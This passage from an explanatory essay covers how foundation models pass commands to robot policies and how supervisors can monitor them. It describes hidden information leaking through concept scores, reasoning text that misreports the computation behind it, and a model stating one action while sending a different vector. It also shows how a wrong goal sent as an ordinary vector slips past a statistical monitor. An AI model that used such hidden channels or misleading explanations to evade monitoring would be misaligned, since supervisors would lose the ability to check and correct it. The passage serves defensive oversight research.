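Soft scores carried much more information than the concepts did, even when the concepts were irrelevant to the task. Adding more random concepts increased this leakage. The researchers tried training the concepts before the task, adding unlabelled coordinates for the extra information and removing correlations between coordinates, but none of these fully prevented the leakage.

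*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that the scores are a projection of the image into fewer dimensions, which keeps some of the image's structure. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the 9 and the 0 get different scores for "is a 4" even though neither is a 4.

Leakage also makes a supervisor's corrections unreliable, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out. In the cup example, a supervisor who raises the score from 0.8 to 0.9 to stress that the cup is fragile would send it towards the edge. Rounding the score to yes or no removes the hidden signal in this example. The network could then send extra information only by giving some wrong answers, and engineers can look for these in scenes where they know the right answers.

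Rounding hurts performance if the named concepts leave out something the robot needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the task from leakage about other concepts. A designer might tolerate leakage about the task to improve performance, but the names would then no longer describe everything the policy receives. The paper's experiments use classifiers, and a robot policy trained on reward might exploit leakage more or less than they do.

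### Readable messages and hidden computation

The main argument for text is that people or other programs can monitor it. Developers already monitor chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. The main objection is that the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer.

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) intervened on the reasoning to test whether it is reliable whenever the model needs it to reach its answer, as some researchers had hoped. They distinguish four levels of necessity and found monitoring failures at all three levels they could measure.

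Training can also make reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studies the effect of rewards that don't capture what the designer wants. It lists other threats, including training under pressure from a monitor and reasoning in vectors instead of words. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers disclose a measurement for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. The conditions are ordered, and the earliest one that isn't met shows where monitoring first failed.

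In Hi Robot, the policy receives only a text command from the large model, such as "pick up plastic bowl". Unlike chain of thought, this command can't misreport the message, because it is the message, though it may leave out the model's reasons. LCB lacks this guarantee because its large model can write "I will move the blue cube" while sending the policy only a vector. If the two disagree, the robot follows the vector, and a supervisor who reads the sentence is misinformed.

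Steerable Policies contains both kinds of text. One version of its large model writes an explanation before each command, and only the command reaches the policy. The model learned to write these explanations from examples that Gemini wrote to justify commands already chosen. The tests suggest that the explanations may help the model choose well, but a supervisor should trust the command more than the explanation.

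Even text commands could acquire hidden meanings, which is a form of leakage. If designers trained the foundation model and the policy together for reward, "pick up the cup" might come to mean a fast grasp and "grab the cup" a slow one. Training the policy on commands with fixed labels, as Hi Robot does, makes this less likely.

### Monitoring a vector

A supervisor can't read a vector, but a program can check its range, log it and compare it with past vectors. For the 16-number vector, let $m_i$ be the average of coordinate $i$ in the log and $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation. The monitor could compute

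$$D^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \left(\frac{z_i - m_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

and raise an alarm when $D^2$ passes a threshold. If the coordinates vary independently and are roughly normal, $D^2$ averages 16 and exceeds 39.3 about once in a thousand vectors.

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) judges monitors by how often they raise an alarm during successful attempts and how soon they do so during failures. At eight vectors a second, a 20-second attempt involves 160 vectors, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

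$$1 - 0.999^{160} \approx 15\%$$

if the vectors are independent. Consecutive vectors are usually similar, so the true figure would be lower, but a designer may still have to raise the threshold and accept that the monitor will miss more real problems.

Such a monitor could detect a broken camera, a badly fitted adapter or a kitchen unlike any in the log, but it would miss a wrong goal sent as an ordinary vector. Suppose the robot has often put cups near the edge of a draining board, and somebody now asks for the cup to go away from the edge. If the foundation model sends one of the vectors previously used for placing cups near the edge, every number is in range and $D^2$ may be 15, so the monitor would not flag it. A supervisor who read "put the cup at the edge" would notice the mistake. Comparing the vector only with those logged for similar requests would help if the log contained enough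 of them.

Other monitors use more than the vector. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which uses two detectors. One detects erratic movement by checking statistically whether the policy's planned actions stay consistent from moment to moment. The other uses a vision-language model to judge from video of the robot whether the task is progressing. The second detector could catch the misplaced cup, but only after the robot's movement has made the mistake visible.

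*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a probe on a VLA's internal layers to predict failures and their type. It also sets limits on the rates of missed failures and false alarms. On unfamiliar tasks, where a supervisor would most need these limits, they held in up to 86 per cent of runs, against at most 21 per cent for other methods. They still failed in at least 14 per cent of runs.

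A designer can also combine the forms. The foundation model could send the speed limit and the minimum distance from the edge as fields, and everything else as a vector. A program would check the fields and keep the robot's movements within those limits, so the vector couldn't override them. The supervisor would know how fast the cup can come down and how close to the edge it can go, but not whether the robot has picked up the right cup.
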